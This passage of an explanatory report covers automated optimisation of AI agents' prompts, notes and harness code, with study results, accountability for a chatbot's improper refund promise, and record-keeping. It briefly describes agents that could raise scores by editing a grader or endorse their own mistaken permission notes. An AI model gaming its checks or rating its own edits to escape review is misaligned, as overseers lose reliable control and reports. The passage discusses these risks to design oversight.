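Tampered feedback can also corrupt an optimised prompt, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*. A defence they tested reduced the effect.

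### Agents that edit their own notes

An agent can also change its own instructions or memory while it works, so that a lesson from one task affects the next. Nobody approves the change before it takes effect.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that such notes can suddenly lose most of their content. Their case study used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do tasks with simulated everyday apps. A model rewrote the agent's whole context, the text it receives as input, at every step:

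| | Length of context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 63.7 |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7 |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1 |

A single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text in the agent's notes, and the agent then did worse than it had with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. One case doesn't show how often collapse happens or how much it typically reduces accuracy, but any method that has a model rewrite the full text at each step carries the same risk.

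Their own method, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), never asks a model to rewrite the whole text. It divides the work among three roles, which one model can fill:

1. The Generator attempts a task and marks which existing notes were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and extracts lessons from what went right and wrong.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into short separate entries, and ordinary code adds them to the notes.

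Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. Another step removes near-duplicate entries. A bad model call can still add a false lesson, but it can't delete all the other entries.

ACE beat other strong methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the gains didn't come from a stronger model writing the notes. ACE could also learn without labelled answers, from signals in the environment as the agent worked.

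Zhang and colleagues argue that language models benefit from long, detailed notes, and they criticise GEPA for treating brevity as a strength. This seems to conflict with TextReg, where narrow rules hurt performance when the task was deliberately changed. The findings could both be right, because AppWorld tasks use the same apps repeatedly, so a detail about one app stays useful. Long notes also cost more to run. At $0.20 per million tokens, an 18,282-token context costs about $3,650 per million requests.

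A team can run ACE before deployment and approve the finished notes like any other prompt. If the agent keeps learning in use, a person can only check the notes afterwards. Separate entries make this easier, because a reviewer can read the day's additions and delete one without changing the rest. The helpful and harmful counts are a poor substitute for that review, because the model produces them. An agent that wrongly notes that it may waive a fee could keep marking the note as helpful. A safer design lets the agent record facts about its tools but keeps refund limits and permissions in code that it can't edit.

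### When the optimiser edits the code as well

Much of an agent's behaviour depends on its harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser that can change all three. A coding agent investigates failed runs by reading their traces and the harness code, then writes a patch. AutoSaddler tests the patch on the same small batch of tasks and, if the score improves, tests it again on a separate development set, used as the selection set. The coding agent has no access to the evaluation code or benchmark data, so it cannot raise the score by changing the grader.

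The resulting harnesses beat the originals by 9.0 points on GAIA2 (assistant tasks on a simulated phone), 9.6 on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a command-line environment). The Terminal-Bench gain equals four of the 40 test tasks. A second, independent search on GAIA2 reached 58.6%, a gain of 5.6 points, compared with 62.0% for the first search.

The checks mattered more than any other component. Without the development set and the step that compares results before and after each patch, the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 50.6%, below the original harness's 53.0%. In that version, one patch added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary message tool. The share of previously solved development tasks that now failed rose from 8% to 22%. The full system produced a similar faulty patch early in its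 search, but its checks blocked it.

Patches to code broke fewer working tasks than patches to text (8% compared with 17%) and fixed nearly as many failures. This is a good reason to allow code changes if the approver can review code.

An average score can hide what such an optimiser breaks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced 16 evolved agents built on GPT-5.4, using four methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks. One harness allowed changes to its inner code, while the other allowed changes only to outer layers such as prompts, skills and configuration. They ran each agent eight times on every task. Reliability here means the average success rate, and a task counts as covered if the agent solves it at least once.

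Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but all 16 agents lost some tasks that the original had covered and gained others. These are the results for one harness on 97 banking tasks:

| Method | Change in reliability | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.4 | 15 | 4 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | 13 | 10 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | 10 | 6 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | 7 | 6 |

AHE and HyperAgents score almost equally well on reliability, but HyperAgents lost more than twice as many tasks. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because an agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all eight attempts about 17% of the time. Still, an approver should see which tasks a candidate has lost, because losing the ability to cancel a stolen card is unacceptable even if losing ten obscure requests may be acceptable.

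Eight of the 11 more reliable agents cost more per run than the original. Seven of eight evolved agents covered fewer tasks than the original on a different general-task benchmark, but seven of eight covered more on a different coding benchmark.

Wang and colleagues used these findings to revise one of the methods. The new version raised reliability by 3.5 to 7.9 points in the four settings and lost between one and five tasks in each. These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed the revision after studying the same benchmarks, so it needs to be tested on others.

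### Who is answerable

Suppose the refund assistant promises a customer a full refund 45 days after delivery, following a sentence that an optimiser wrote. Several people and companies could still have prevented the promise.

The metric's designer decided what the optimiser would reward, so if the metric ignored refund policy, an improper promise was foreseeable. In the designer's defence, people often discover their criteria only after seeing bad outputs. If a product generates its own scoring criteria, there may be no designer in the usual sense, only someone who accepted the suggested rubric.

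One argument for holding the approver responsible is that they were the last person who could have stopped the prompt. This argument is strong if the harmful sentence was easy to spot or the test report showed violations. It is much weaker if the approver had ten minutes to review a long prompt and only one average score to go on. Some harmful effects also can't be seen in the text. An organisation that makes an approver formally responsible without providing the time or evidence needed to review the prompt is mainly deciding who will be blamed if it causes harm.

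The deploying company chose to use the optimiser, gave the agent its tools and profits from the savings. It can also pay compensation and withdraw the prompt. It makes little difference to the customer whether an employee or a program wrote the sentence. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports holding the company responsible. A tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for wrong advice about refunds from its website chatbot, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts and wasn't about prompt optimisation.

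The vendor built the optimiser and knows its typical faults better than any customer. It may also supply the default metric and the reflection model. But it usually doesn't know the customer's refund policy and can't judge whether a particular rule is correct. Vendors' terms and instructions put most of the checking on the customer. Microsoft offers its preview without a service-level agreement and recommends against using it in production. AWS's *Recommendations* tells customers to review and test the output before applying it. Microsoft's guide to scheduled runs makes the application team responsible for the safe test environment, the reviewed labels and the release rules.

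These statements help settle what a company can expect from its vendor, but not what either owes the person who was promised the refund, who normally isn't a party to their contract. A warning also wouldn't necessarily excuse a vendor whose product failed to work as described, for example by releasing a candidate that nobody had approved.

The company is the natural party to answer to the customer. Responsibility behind the scenes should depend on who could most easily have prevented the harm:

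| What happened | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The metric never checked refund policy | The metric's designer |
| The report showed 12% of replies outside policy, and the prompt was approved anyway | The approver |
| The rule was correct until the refund period changed | The company's maintainer |
| The product released a different version from the approved one | The vendor |

More than one row can apply. A designer may have left out the policy check, and an approver may have missed an obvious sentence.

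### Records worth keeping

Nobody can tell these cases apart later without records from the time of the decision. A useful file for each release contains:

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Metric | Code, rubric and weights, with the prompt of any model judge |
| Data | Task identifiers, the split into sets, and the source of labels and feedback |
| Seed prompt | Full text and author |
| Models | Exact versions and settings of the target, reflection and judge models |
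| Candidates | Text and task-by-task scores, including rejected candidates |
| Approval | Name, date, exact version approved, evidence seen and reasons |
| Use | When the version went live, and when and why the team withdrew it |

Rejected candidate prompts are worth keeping because the expected selection noise depends on how many prompts the optimiser tried. Recording the evidence the approver saw matters as much as recording the approver's name, since a signature doesn't show whether anyone had counted policy violations.

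Production traces can contain customers' names, orders and complaints, so keeping them all indefinitely puts privacy at risk. Foundry removes private content by default when it builds a dataset from traces. For most purposes, a company can keep redacted tasks with identifiers and restrict access to the originals.

The team must also be able to restore the previous version quickly, but restoring it doesn't undo what the agent did under the new one. If prompt B was live for a week, the company still has to find the customers who received improper promises and decide whether to honour those promises. It can find those customers only if each reply's trace records which version of the prompt was used.
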